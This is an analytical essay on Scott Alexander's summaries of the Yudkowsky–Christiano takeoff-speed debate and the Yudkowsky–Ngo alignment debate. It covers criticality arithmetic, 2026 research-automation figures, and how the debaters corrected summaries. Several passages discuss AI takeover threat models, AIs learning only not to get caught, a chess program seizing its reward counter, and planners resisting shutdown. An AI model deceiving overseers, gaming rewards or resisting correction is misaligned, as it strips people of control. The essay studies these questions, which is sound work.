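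Alexander leaves out a good reply that Christiano gave to this kind of argument in the live chat that night. Christiano said cultural change overtook biological evolution when it became about as fast as evolution, not when it became infinitely fast. He asked why AI should overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, when a system that took a year to do so would already be keeping pace with them.

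### Working out the reactor comparison

Neither the log nor the post includes the arithmetic behind the comparison, so the calculations here are this report's own. They start with one unit and multiply it by the factor in every round.

| Rounds | Factor 0.999 | Factor 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

Yudkowsky is right that the threshold is sharp. The two factors differ by only 0.2%, but after 10,000 rounds one result is almost 500 million times the other. This gap can arise without a technical breakthrough between the two systems.

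The table also shows that they still look similar after 100 rounds. At a factor of 1.001, a doubling takes about 693 rounds, which is 58 years if a round lasts a month and 29 days if it lasts an hour. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on the length of a round as well as the factor.

Yudkowsky's example also leaves out the people who are still doing research. Suppose they contribute one unit of improvement in every round, and each unit leads to *k* more in the next. If *k* is below 1, the output per round settles at

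1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

People's work is then multiplied by 10 when *k* is 0.9, by 100 at 0.99 and by 1,000 at 0.999. So AI that can't sustain its own improvement can still speed up research enormously as long as people keep supplying ideas, just as a reactor below the threshold multiplies the neutrons from an outside source.

If *k* starts at 0.9 and rises by 0.01 a year, the multiplier climbs as follows:

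| Year | *k* | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 7.5 | 0.975 | 40 |
| 8.75 | 0.9875 | 80 |
| 10 | 1 | No limit |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the example Christiano gave in the chat, where AI research becomes twice as fast, then doubles in speed again after six months and again after three. If world output rose in step with the multiplier, this growth would also meet his criterion for a slow takeoff. But if *k* rose five times as fast, the multiplier would double within the first year, and he would be wrong.

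The formula assumes that each round is short compared with the time *k* takes to change. Near the threshold, the output takes many rounds to settle, about 1,000 when *k* is 0.999. If that assumption holds, the comparison supports Yudkowsky on what happens after the threshold and, if *k* rises slowly, Christiano on what happens before it. It can't show how quickly *k* will rise, which is what they disagree about.

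### "No equivalent of neutron decay"

Alexander objects that AI has "no equivalent of neutron decay", so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already critical "in some sense". But a reactor stays below the threshold because it loses neutrons in ways other than decay. Some escape from the pile, as Yudkowsky mentions in *Cascades Cycles Insight*, an earlier essay that tells the story of the first reactor. Others hit atoms that absorb them without splitting.

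Alexander is still right that self-improvement differs from a nuclear chain reaction, because a neutron disappears when it splits an atom, whereas a better algorithm remains in use. An AI with a factor of 0.999 therefore wouldn't slowly become stupid, though a literal reading of the first table suggests it would.

The comparison works if the factor applies to new improvements rather than to the AI's total ability. Without human help, one improvement at a factor of 0.999 leads to 0.999 more, then slightly fewer each round, until the total levels off at 1,000. At 1.001, the total reaches about 22 million after 10,000 rounds. The weaker AI keeps its gains but gradually stops improving, which is what Christiano meant by fizzling out, in the passage Alexander had just quoted. Alexander's word "consistently" excludes AIs that fizzle out in this way.

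Diminishing returns can lower the factor in self-improvement, as lost neutrons do in a reactor. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more work. Reactor operators set the factor by arranging the uranium, whereas in self-improvement each improvement changes it, by making the AI better at finding ideas but leaving fewer easy ones to find. A system's factor might start at 1.001 and drop below 1 a few rounds later. Yudkowsky's example holds the factor constant, so it doesn't address this possibility.

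### Elon Musk with an editable brain

Alexander's replacement does address it. He imagines Elon Musk swapping his brain for a computer with the same abilities, which Musk can read and rewrite. Musk also becomes immortal and retires from the world to study AI and tinker with his own algorithms. Alexander thinks Musk would probably become superintelligent eventually, and asks how long it would take.

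Suppose Musk needs a year for a first breakthrough that raises his IQ by one point. The next could take longer, because he has already found the easiest one, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. Alexander says an intelligence explosion requires the gain in intelligence to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding breakthroughs.

This is a threshold too. If each breakthrough takes 10% less time than the last, Musk gains 50 points in just under ten years, and his IQ grows without limit by the end of the tenth year. If each takes 10% longer, the same 50 points take about 1,160 years. Alexander prefers his account to the reactor comparison, but it relies on the same idea of criticality, with breakthroughs in place of neutrons. When he describes the reactor comparison, he gives Yudkowsky's 0.999 as 0.99.

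Alexander's version is better in one respect, because he names the two forces that set the factor. He also gives some evidence for the growing difficulty, citing research that shows science needs exponentially more researchers to keep making discoveries at a constant rate. But he gives no evidence for his claim that other considerations seem to overwhelm this effect in AI. Rapid progress in AI doesn't prove it, since companies were also spending much more on research.

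In Alexander's version, Musk can work on his own source code, which Yudkowsky said humans have no experience of doing. But Musk has no copies of himself to experiment on, which Yudkowsky also mentioned, and he gets no extra hardware, whereas Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. Alexander partly makes up for this by listing assumptions he thinks lie behind Yudkowsky's view. One is that an AI as clever as Musk could be twice as clever tomorrow, with more hardware and some ordinary progress by human programmers. That is a fair guess from what Yudkowsky wrote.

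Alexander's substitute leaves out the outside people whose steady stream of ideas lets a weak self-improver speed up research, because Musk works alone. Musk also starts with full human general intelligence, whereas Christiano was writing about systems that have much less.

Alexander also leaves out Yudkowsky's central point. A few paragraphs later, he says Yudkowsky has to assume that the terrain is "full of gaps", including a giant one where better technology brings no returns until superintelligence arrives. But Yudkowsky chose the reactor example to show that he doesn't need a gap. The factor can rise from 0.998 to 0.999 to 1.001 while technical work continues at the same pace, and the output will still change completely.

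Alexander later came closer to this in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, where he observes that the face of Mount Everest is continuous and nobody should ski down it. The post discusses a model by researcher Tom Davidson. He expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

### The interns

After explaining Yudkowsky's side, Alexander guesses how Christiano would reply. Research combines human and AI labor, and as AI improves, each breakthrough will need less human work. Just before the human work reaches zero, it would already be down to something like 0.001 hours per breakthrough, so losing the last of it wouldn't matter much.

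Alexander could have taken this argument from Christiano's essay, which makes it in a section on full automation, instead of guessing at it. Yudkowsky commented on that section 37 minutes after the reactor comparison, saying it was a poor description of how cars replaced horses or how Go programs stopped needing people. Alexander's version of Christiano's argument is accurate, but he leaves out Yudkowsky's reply.

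Yudkowsky also asked Christiano directly whether his prediction would fail if AI sped up everything except the editors who approve research papers. Christiano said the prediction was about the output of the whole system, including its real bottlenecks, and that it would be wrong if human gatekeepers held that output back forever. Alexander should have reported what Christiano conceded next, which was that he thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

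Alexander instead invents two replies for Yudkowsky. One is that no AI can do two-thirds of groundbreaking AI research, because anything able to do that much could do all of it. Alexander thinks this is wrong because interns in some laboratories do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor to solve certain problems. He concludes that some level of intelligence must be enough for two-thirds of the job.

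His example is weaker than it looks because interns are human, so they already have the general intelligence that Yudkowsky thinks narrow AI lacks. Some of them later become professors with the same brain. The example shows that general minds differ in skill, but not that a much less general system could do most of the same work.

Even if Alexander is right, the last part of the process could be steep. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do theirs at the same speed as before. A laboratory that automates two-thirds of its work becomes three times as fast, one that automates 90% becomes ten times as fast, and one that automates 99% becomes a hundred times as fast. The speedup is 1/(1 − share automated), the same formula as for the reactor with an outside source.

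The other invented reply is that AI will pass through all these levels within hours or days. Alexander answers that Codex probably made AI research a little easier, yet nobody thought superintelligence was days away. This objection is reasonable if Codex counts as a mediocre self-improver, but Yudkowsky could say that it was far too weak to count.

### AI research in 2026

Some of these claims are now easier to check, because AI companies use their own systems heavily in research. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which the company defines as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it, even when the work would keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before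 June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people.

These are the company's own measurements, and hours are a poor measure of usefulness. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

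This supports Alexander's conclusion about interns better than his own example did, because these interns are machines. They may not do two-thirds of the work, but they do a substantial part of it without being able to run the laboratory, which counts against the first reply he invented for Yudkowsky. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, which fits the 1/(1 − share) formula.

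The evidence also favors Christiano on the order of events. Codex appeared in 2021, so if it counts as a mediocre self-improver, such systems have existed for five years without a great one. But the interval Yudkowsky had in mind, a month or an hour, ends when a great self-improver arrives, so nobody can measure it yet. How long the loop has been running depends partly on the definition. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. Alexander understands Christiano to be using a similarly broad definition, under which the loop had already started with Codex, while Yudkowsky was interested in when the loop can keep itself going.

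Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how close it is to doing so. They measured algorithmic efficiency by how little computation a company needs to train a model of a given ability. Christiano had proposed much the same measure in the chat, after Yudkowsky asked what anyone would put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Yudkowsky thought it would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

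The economists then ask how much the rate of improvement rises when efficiency is 1% higher and human labor and computing power are held fixed. If it rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself. If it rises by less, growth gradually slows in percentage terms, which they call "fizzling out". The calculation includes both diminishing returns and the help that better AI gives to research, so Alexander's missing equivalent of neutron decay is a standard part of the economics.

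The paper's threshold is much less abrupt than Yudkowsky's. Suppose the rate of improvement is proportional to efficiency raised to the power 0.999 in one case and 1.001 in the other. By the time ordinary exponential growth would have raised efficiency 22,000-fold, the first case reaches about 21,000 and the second about 23,200. The second eventually reaches infinity, but that takes a hundred times as long. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it follows from a simple version of its equations. Yudkowsky had said that Christiano's claim was "straight-up not how simple continuous toy models" of self-improvement work. This model does work that way, because its threshold determines whether growth speeds up, not whether it continues.

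Cunningham and colleagues base their estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point over those 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

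The economists call this a rough calculation and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the result is about 4%. But they also think the benefit per point is rising, and because the estimate is an average since early 2025, the recent figure could be well above 9%. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. So AI may soon be able to do the brilliant professor's part of the work.

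Crossing the threshold might also produce only what they call a "growth spurt". If training depends on two processes that use equal resources and AI cuts one's use to zero, overall efficiency doubles and then stalls until someone improves the other. Shortages of computing power or data could have a similar effect, as Alexander suggested in his caveat about chips.

They think acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow abilities such as programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, than in the broad abilities that drive the economy. This is awkward for Christiano because, even if he is right that mediocre self-improvers come first, AI research could speed up sharply without much economic growth beforehand to give warning.

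## Whether the participants recognized their positions

Alexander talked to both Christiano and Yudkowsky before he published, and each conversation is evident in one of the posts. This doesn't show that either man had read the post, let alone approved of it.

Early in the April post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that the "gradualist torch" has passed from Robin Hanson to Christiano. He adds that the label is relative, because Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. This is close to the 30% that Christiano gave when he discussed the Olympiad bet. Alexander had followed the dispute for years, but he thought Christiano was surer of a gradual takeoff until the two of them talked. So a participant corrected Alexander on one point before the post appeared.

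The rest of the post doesn't reflect the correction. Alexander later writes that Christiano "thinks it will go crazy slowly", and near the end he describes him as believing that everything will grow at a steady rate. Alexander also reports that the chance forecasters gave Christiano's criterion of coming true fell by about 4%, to 69%, which he counts as a move towards Yudkowsky. But if Christiano himself gave slow takeoff about 67%, the forecasters were also moving towards Christiano.

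Yudkowsky's contribution to the January post is its closing answer, about discounting people's confidence in their plans. Alexander introduces it with "I asked Eliezer about this", just after raising doubts about both oracles and boxed AIs, so readers can't tell which doubt Yudkowsky was answering. Yudkowsky doesn't comment on Alexander's account of the debate, and Alexander doesn't mention showing it to him.

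### Replies in public

Ngo replied to the January post within two weeks. Alexander published it on 18 January 2022, and MIRI's newsletter of 31 January lists both his review of "the first part of the Yudkowsky/Ngo debate" and "Richard Ngo's reply". That reply is the first place to check whether Ngo recognized his position in the post, but the newsletter doesn't describe it. Ngo could have written to thank Alexander, correct him or continue the argument, so the listing alone isn't evidence for or against Alexander's summary.

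The newsletter's wording does show that MIRI took the post to be a review of the *first part* of the debate, which makes it easier to excuse Alexander for leaving out the second log.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all worked at MIRI, but a link in its newsletter doesn't show what any of them thought of the linked piece. The same list includes Evan Hubinger's positive case for how people might succeed at alignment, which hardly matches Yudkowsky's outlook. A month later, MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) mentioned that Alexander "gives his take" on Yudkowsky's essay about biological forecasts of AGI, again without assessing what Alexander wrote.

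That newsletter also announced the question session that closed the series. MIRI opened a discussion thread for all the conversations and named Wednesday 2 March as the day when Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah were most likely to answer. The thread drew about 200 comments. Readers could have asked Ngo or Yudkowsky there about the January post, although the thread was about the conversations themselves. They couldn't have asked Christiano that day whether the April post was fair to him, because it didn't exist yet.

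None of these announcements records what Christiano, Yudkowsky, Soares or Bensinger thought of either post, so they are not evidence that any of the four approved or objected. The lack of corrections here doesn't imply consent, even though Yudkowsky was quick to correct Ngo's summaries in the first log. Ngo had written those summaries for Yudkowsky to correct, whereas Alexander had published a finished blog post for his own readers. Any of the four may also have commented in a thread or on social media.

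### The 2022 chat

Alexander and Yudkowsky followed up the MIRI conversations with a Discord chat of more than three hours, and they published the log in 2023. Its preface dates the chat to 2022, but the log shows only clock times, not the day. Alexander cites something he wrote after the January post, so the chat came after that post, but it may have come before or after the April one. Neither man mentions Christiano or takeoff speeds, so the chat is evidence only about the Ngo debate.

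Before asking his first question, Alexander confirmed with Yudkowsky that they could both edit the log before its release. At the end, Alexander told him to edit it however he wanted. According to the preface, the editing was light. The published version marks one cut, of three paragraphs on decision theory that Yudkowsky thought would only encourage bad reasoning on the subject.

With these rights, either man could have removed any criticism Yudkowsky made of the January post, so its absence from the log is weak evidence that he made none. But people seldom add confusions to their own side of a transcript, so where Alexander admits to being confused and leaves the admission in, it is good evidence that he was.

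### The post that Yudkowsky agreed with

Yudkowsky did endorse one post that came out of the Ngo log, though it was *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* rather than the January post. It follows up another idea from the first log, where Yudkowsky had remarked that a cat's visual cortex isn't part of its mouse-catching loop to the extent that missing a mouse doesn't adjust the cortex. Alexander asks why some parts of the brain should learn from success and failure while others don't.

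Alexander begins with someone who visits Lion Country and gets mauled. Through ordinary reinforcement learning, the brain should then give less weight to plans like visiting Lion Country. But suppose the visual cortex learned in the same way. Recognizing a lion is unpleasant, so the cortex would learn to stop recognizing lions, and a lion would eat you. He concludes that the brain has behavioral parts, which improve when pleasure and pain train them, and epistemic parts, which the same training would make worse.

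The line between acting and finding things out is fuzzy. Turning your head to look at a yellowish blob in the corner of your eye is a behavior, but you do it to learn something. Most people would look, but someone who suspects he is behind on his taxes may dread opening his budgeting program and put it off while his finances deteriorate. Alexander speculates that taxes are too new for the brain to have a proper place for them, so it handles them partly with machinery that reward can train. If the brain used only that machinery for taxes, people could train themselves to believe they had already paid. If just 5% of the machinery were trainable, they might still learn not to check. On this account, motivated reasoning, the habit of believing what is comfortable, would happen when the brain uses trainable machinery to work out facts.

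Alexander published readers' objections to the premise in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. Phil, a reader, pointed out that a reinforcement learner tries to maximize its total reward. Seeing a tiger is unpleasant, but failing to see one is much worse, so reward could train the visual cortex to see tigers. Alexander replied by imagining that he buys Bitcoin, looks at the price every day and never sells. A green arrow always feels better than a red one, and he is never punished for misreading it, yet he doesn't start to see green arrows. He accepted that this could have another explanation, since a change that made red arrows look green might damage the rest of his sight.

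Another reader preferred the usual account, that people deceive themselves because sincere people are more convincing. Alexander said that this explains why people deceive themselves but not how. Humans have about 20,000 genes, most of which make proteins for basic jobs, and he thinks each instruction that a theory requires the genome to give the brain should count heavily against that theory. His own theory needs few new instructions because the brain already learns from reward.

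In the chat, Alexander brought up the post and said he wasn't sure that Yudkowsky endorsed his interpretation. Yudkowsky said he agreed with it, including Alexander's guess that he already knew it. He added that motivated reasoning is "definitely built-in", but in a way that suggests it evolved by the easiest route from parts that already existed. This is close to Alexander's point about the genome.

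Alexander developed an idea from the log into something Yudkowsky accepted. But the idea is a theory about brains, and agreeing with it doesn't commit Yudkowsky to any part of Alexander's account of Ngo, planners or dangerous AI. The later post is also more careful. Its best examples, the turned head and the unopened budget, straddle its two categories, whereas the January post sorts AIs into tools and agents and then has trouble placing Ngo's planner. Yudkowsky could easily have agreed with one post and objected to the other.

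### Evolution and childhood

Alexander's first question in the chat compared AIs to children whose parents punish them for stealing. Most of these children come to feel a real aversion to stealing, while a few learn only not to get caught. He asked whether AIs would likewise learn only not to get caught, and whether Yudkowsky thought this was merely possible or overwhelmingly likely.

Alexander had also wondered about probabilities in January, and this time he got a more helpful answer. Yudkowsky expected everything Alexander had named to go wrong at once, along with several other things. He thought that even if one or three of them turned out exactly as they do in ordinary children, that wouldn't be enough to save anyone. This explains why Yudkowsky discounts other people's plans so heavily, which wasn't clear from the numbers quoted in the January post.

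Yudkowsky then explained why training an AI isn't like raising a child. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but the cold doesn't contain instructions for making fur. An animal needs more innate machinery to grow a coat in response to cold than to grow one regardless. Likewise, he argued, a good upbringing produces a moral adult because evolution has already supplied the machinery, and an AI that gets the same upbringing won't have it.

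Alexander offered a rival explanation that needs no special mental machinery. A five-year-old tries to steal a cookie when he thinks nobody will notice, but he is bad at judging this and his parents catch him. His brain settles on "never steal" and he never tests the rule again. Yudkowsky accepted that a child could learn to avoid a red button this way, but he didn't think the same was true of stealing, because people seem to have innate machinery for detecting cheats. They do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about testing a rule, when the rule concerns cheating than when it concerns letters and numbers.

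Alexander, who said he was weak on these algorithms, asked how evolution differs from gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its connections to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky answered that the human genome holds little information. Its three billion base pairs, each of four possible kinds, hold 750 megabytes. If 90% of that is junk and a tenth of the remainder wires up neurons, about 7.5 megabytes specify a brain with 100 trillion connections. Everything else in an adult's head has to develop from those megabytes as the person grows and learns. Gradient descent works directly on much larger networks, so there is no reason to expect it to find the same compact machinery.

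Alexander then asked whether an engineer could build an AI with the same size and structural parameters as a brain, feed it the same training data and get the same morality. He expected the answer to be yes, perhaps by definition. Yudkowsky thought the answer was so obviously no that he first checked whether Alexander agreed. He said the data of a human lifetime "ain't even formatted right for gradient descent". When Alexander reread the exchange, he realized he had missed that humans learn in two ways, through evolution and childhood, at different times and by different methods, while an AI does both in one step by one method. Yudkowsky agreed that this would produce the confusion, though he didn't expect AGI to come entirely from systems that learn that way.

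Alexander may have conceded too much. If "structural parameters" include the brain's innate wiring and its rules for learning, then a copy with the same experiences should turn out much the same, as Alexander said. Yudkowsky was answering a question about a brain-sized network and gradient descent, and he acknowledged that he might have misunderstood it. Yudkowsky's practical point holds either way, because nobody can write those rules down. He had just told Alexander that researchers have no idea how genes build empathy.

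The January post already mixes the two kinds of learning, as when Alexander writes "if you evolve a tool AI through reinforcement learning". To explain why training goes wrong, he first says that evolution programs people through dopamine, which works within a lifetime. A paragraph later he uses the example of sex and birth control, which depends on selection over many generations. The switch does little harm there, since both examples show that a learner may pick up something other than what its trainer wanted.

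This does more harm in Alexander's theory of willpower. Yudkowsky was talking about what "in the past promoted genetic fitness", over the generations that shaped the species. Alexander changed this to what had produced reward in one addict's life, most likely because of the confusion he found in the chat.

### The Minecraft player

Alexander described an AI that learns to play Minecraft by earning rewards for achievements such as finding diamonds and slaying dragons. He asked whether it would care only about the next achievement on the list or develop many separate drives for things like food and good tools, as humans did. Yudkowsky asked whether the AI had general intelligence or was just good at the game, and called these "incredibly different cases". Alexander said he might not have the right concepts to think clearly about the difference.

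Yudkowsky first considered the narrow AI. He supposed that DeepMind would build it like AlphaGo, with one network to evaluate situations, another to suggest actions, and a search through possible futures. A superintelligence examining it would notice strange blind spots. But if the AI works in the same environment it trained in, any error that would show up in use has probably already shown up in training and been removed, so the researchers see an excellent player and celebrate.

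He thought people might even be able to safely train a general AI like this, but only if its training environment matched the real one exactly, nothing it did in training could hurt its operators, its makers specified everything they wanted, and it was no smarter than a human. He said alignment is a problem because no known task that could save the world from other AGIs meets these conditions. Usually, people either can't turn what they really want into something a program can score or can't train the AI in the environment where they need it.

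The answer fits poorly with the January post's story of the chess program that seizes its reward counter. By Yudkowsky's account, chess is close to the safest case, because a program can score the game perfectly and the board is the same in training as in a real match. Alexander supposes that his program becomes powerful enough to overwhelm humanity, which breaks one of Yudkowsky's conditions. Even so, a reader of the January post would think that the danger starts with giving a machine a reward, and would learn little about the two difficulties that Yudkowsky considered basic.

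### GPT-2 and the blender

Alexander tried to sum up by suggesting that even fairly weak AIs are closer to laser-like consequentialists than humans are. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how they work. He said AlphaGo and similar programs are more consequentialist than humans are most of the time, because searching ahead makes up so much of what they do, while GPT-2 is far less so. If "consequentialist" simply meant "agent-like", as Alexander wrote in a note in the January post, a Go program would usually be more agent-like than a person.

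The remark about GPT-2 puzzled Alexander. He wrote that surely its only "goal" is to imitate text, which it does very consistently. Yudkowsky repeated his definition, a search through possible paths, and added that a consequentialist reaches the kind of outcome it prefers "despite variation in where it starts out". He said GPT-2 very probably does nothing like this, but pointed out that nobody really knew what was going on inside it.

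He gave the example of a blender, which may be very good at blending apples but doesn't have a goal of blending them. He would think differently about a blender that spat out oranges, pushed itself off the kitchen counter, used wires from an electrical socket to burn its way to the fruit, and blended some apples. If it managed this more than once, in different houses, he would suspect that something in it was steering towards blended apples.

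The example distinguishes performing a task reliably from steering towards an outcome, which Alexander had treated as the same thing. It also has a weakness, because the alarming blender does everything itself, whereas Ngo's planner searches without moving anything. Someone who knew only the blender example might think a machine is harmless as long as it doesn't move.

He also told Alexander that GPT-2 is part of a larger system, the training process that created it, which is "sort of consequentialist". Training keeps adjusting the model until it imitates text well, but that doesn't mean the model is trying to imitate text.

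In his question about GPT-2, Alexander assumes that a system's goal is whatever its training rewarded. He makes the same assumption in his story of the chess program and at the end of the January post, where he predicts that dangerous AIs will probably be "some kind of reward-seeking agent".

When Alexander asked what AlphaGo still lacked, Yudkowsky explained that its consequentialism is weak mainly because Go is such a narrow domain. A program that matched AlphaGo by brute-force search on an impossibly powerful computer would be a purer consequentialist but no more dangerous outside the game. Neither would try to improve itself, since that isn't a move in Go. Consequentialism in Yudkowsky's sense therefore varies both in how much of a system's work is search and in how much of the world the search covers. The January post's single line between tools and agents can't represent both kinds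 of variation.

Some of Alexander's questions in the chat reveal no mistake. He described one as a vague prompt to steer Yudkowsky towards a subject he found slightly confusing, and good interviewers ask questions they could partly answer themselves. He also asked about matters that the first log leaves unclear. Yudkowsky seems to have thought they had only made a start. As they finished, he hoped Alexander would come back with more questions, such as "Okay so what does happen inside the AGI then?"

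## Other summaries of the same debates

Ngo, Soares and Shah each summarized the Ngo–Yudkowsky debate while Ngo and Yudkowsky could still correct the summaries. The exchanges about these summaries show which inaccuracies the two debaters minded most. The summaries also show how much of the debate fits into a short account, which helps in judging what Alexander left out.

### Ngo's running summaries

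After each of the first two talks in Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo wrote one of the running summaries. He labelled each paragraph with the speaker and the summarizer, as in "Eliezer, summarized by Richard", so readers can tell whose view it is and who worded it.

Ngo took three drafts to summarize one of Yudkowsky's views about alignment. On 8 September, he wrote that in Yudkowsky's view people's alignment techniques "will not be good enough" for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky objected that this was "literally declaring for lying down and dying". Ngo tried "will be very far from adequate", and Yudkowsky objected again, because "will" still made it an unconditional prediction. Yudkowsky expected people to fail if they carried on as they were, but he didn't think failure was inevitable. Ngo offered to add "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky accepted.

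Yudkowsky made similar corrections to the second summary. Ngo had written that it would be "very hard" to confine an AI's search to a safe region, and Yudkowsky substituted "I don't currently see how to". This changed a claim about the problem into one about his own knowledge, leaving open the possibility that somebody else might know a solution.

Yudkowsky objected most strongly to the weight Ngo gave his ideas. Ngo had called consequentialism "the core concept" that people have trouble grasping, and Yudkowsky asked for "a" instead of "the". Ngo had also singled out the "outcome pump" as a particularly helpful thought experiment. The pump is an imaginary device that selects futures in which a certain outcome occurs and takes whatever action leads to them. Yudkowsky preferred to call it an "attempted explanatory" thought experiment, since he thought most readers hadn't understood it.

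Yudkowsky then wondered why Ngo kept presenting whatever he had happened to mention as "the Key Thing". He suggested two unflattering reasons people do this to MIRI. It makes MIRI look like a group of eccentrics obsessed with odd concepts, and it spares the summarizer from asking whether he is the one stuck on a side issue. He admitted that his own version of events could be self-flattering too.

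Ngo had a good defense. In the second talk, Yudkowsky had said that writing a time-travel story gave him a third example of optimization, after human intelligence and evolution, and that this example made the idea click for him. Ngo chose the outcome pump because it was similar to that example and Yudkowsky had already published an explanation of it. He had emphasized consequentialism because it kept coming up, and he asked what role the concept played in Yudkowsky's thinking if it wasn't central.

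So even a careful summarizer with good evidence can misjudge what matters to Yudkowsky. Alexander takes the same risk in the April post when he calls recursive self-improvement the subject Yudkowsky most wants to discuss. But Yudkowsky had told Ngo that he had "just one view of intelligence" and that his 2008 arguments reflected what Robin Hanson doubted.

Yudkowsky also objected to how Ngo had ended a paragraph with his words "Can I explain how I know that? I'm really not sure I can." In the talk, Yudkowsky then tried at length to explain. He thought Ngo was probably right to cut the attempt, but said that keeping the sentence before it misrepresented how hard he would try. Ngo deleted that sentence. Alexander's quotation about the hypothetical planner has a similar fault in how it presents Ngo's side, since it stops just before Ngo says that Soares has put one of his points well.

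### Soares's notes

Soares wrote his notes on 12 September because he wasn't convinced that Ngo had understood some of Yudkowsky's points. He asked Yudkowsky to look for errors and Ngo to restate the arguments, whether or not he accepted them. He labelled his guesses with phrases such as "Nate's crappy paraphrase" and "my Richard-model".

The notes explain why a plan that works has to be consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense. Soares imagined asking GPT-3 for a plan to save the world. GPT-3 would give a vague plan, and if someone forced it to add detail, the plan would include impossible actions, ignore circumstances and contain steps that undid one another.

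He compared this to picturing a maze. Someone who imagines the walls at random will almost certainly get them wrong. The picture is accurate only to the extent that the person uses evidence about where the walls are, even if nobody would call the process formal reasoning. Similarly, Soares argued, a plan succeeds only to the extent that its steps work together towards an outcome.

Soares also thought Ngo's second summary contained a misreading. Ngo had written that planning makes humans more consequentialist, "especially when we're aware of concepts like utility functions". Yudkowsky had replied that this awareness makes very little difference, because humans are bad at examining their own thinking. Soares suspected that Ngo still thought Yudkowsky's argument depended on AIs reflecting on their own strategies, and hoped the notes would clear this up.

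Yudkowsky praised the laser analogy and strengthened its conclusion, but didn't correct the notes. He said that a powerful planner's resistance to correction is more than a weak default, and described a workshop where people spent several days trying to design a system that would let its operators shut it down, and every proposal failed. He added that the analogy worked for him, but that he already knew why its conclusion was true. His approval is therefore good evidence that Soares understood him, but weaker evidence that the analogy would work for a newcomer.

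Soares's account of Ngo got no such check in the first log. Soares drafted a statement for Ngo to accept or reject, saying that Ngo worked on AIs built from shallow patterns because aligning those would mostly be enough. He suspected that Ngo wouldn't accept it in exactly that form, and the log ends without Ngo's answer.

### Shah's newsletter summary

On 6 November, Shah emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of AI safety research. He asked them to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them, and remarked that conversations are much harder to summarize than papers. Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce the draft and the replies. The version in the Alignment Newsletter has these changes:

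| Shah's draft | Who objected | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's "main argument" | Yudkowsky | "His argument in this dialogue" |
| Expect catastrophe unless people find a way to constrain the goals of plans | Yudkowsky | Expect catastrophe "by default" |
| Ngo hopes to use "narrow AI systems" | Ngo | Systems "not of world-destroying intelligence and agency" |
| Narrow systems could save the world but can't destroy it | Ngo | Deleted |
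| Some AIs could aim at properties of their plans and not at real-world outcomes | Ngo | Plans with properties "that aren't just about outcomes in the world" |
| Yudkowsky finds it "plausible" but unlikely that narrow AI could do alignment research better than humans | Yudkowsky | AI that helps enough to matter is "almost certainly already dangerous" |
| An AI that only states plans "might be an improvement, but not a big one" | Yudkowsky | Deleted |
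| A plan can be dangerous even if no "agent" wanted its goal | Yudkowsky | Deleted |

Shah's draft may also explain why Yudkowsky asked people, at the top of the first log, not to write about his "main idea". Yudkowsky gave recent stumbles by summarizers as the reason. According to the timestamps, he wrote the request 86 minutes after Shah sent a draft with "main argument" in its second sentence.

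Shah agreed to the change but asked whether this was one of several independent arguments, so that losing it would hardly matter, or whether refuting it would greatly change Yudkowsky's outlook. The published wording is safer than the draft's, but it doesn't show how much depends on the argument.

Ngo's objection to "narrow" also applies to Alexander's January post. Ngo told Shah that he meant any system without enough intelligence and agency to destroy the world, including general AIs that only answer questions. He pointed out that humans are general intelligences too, and that this alone doesn't enable a human to destroy the world. Two months later, Alexander presented Ngo's case as a version of the argument for tool AI, though Ngo had already rejected a milder form of that description. MIRI hadn't yet published the emails, so Alexander couldn't have read them, but he could have learned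 of the objection by sending Ngo a draft.

The mistake was easy to make, because even MIRI's index of the series summarizes Ngo's 25 September document as an argument about what "narrow AI" will achieve.

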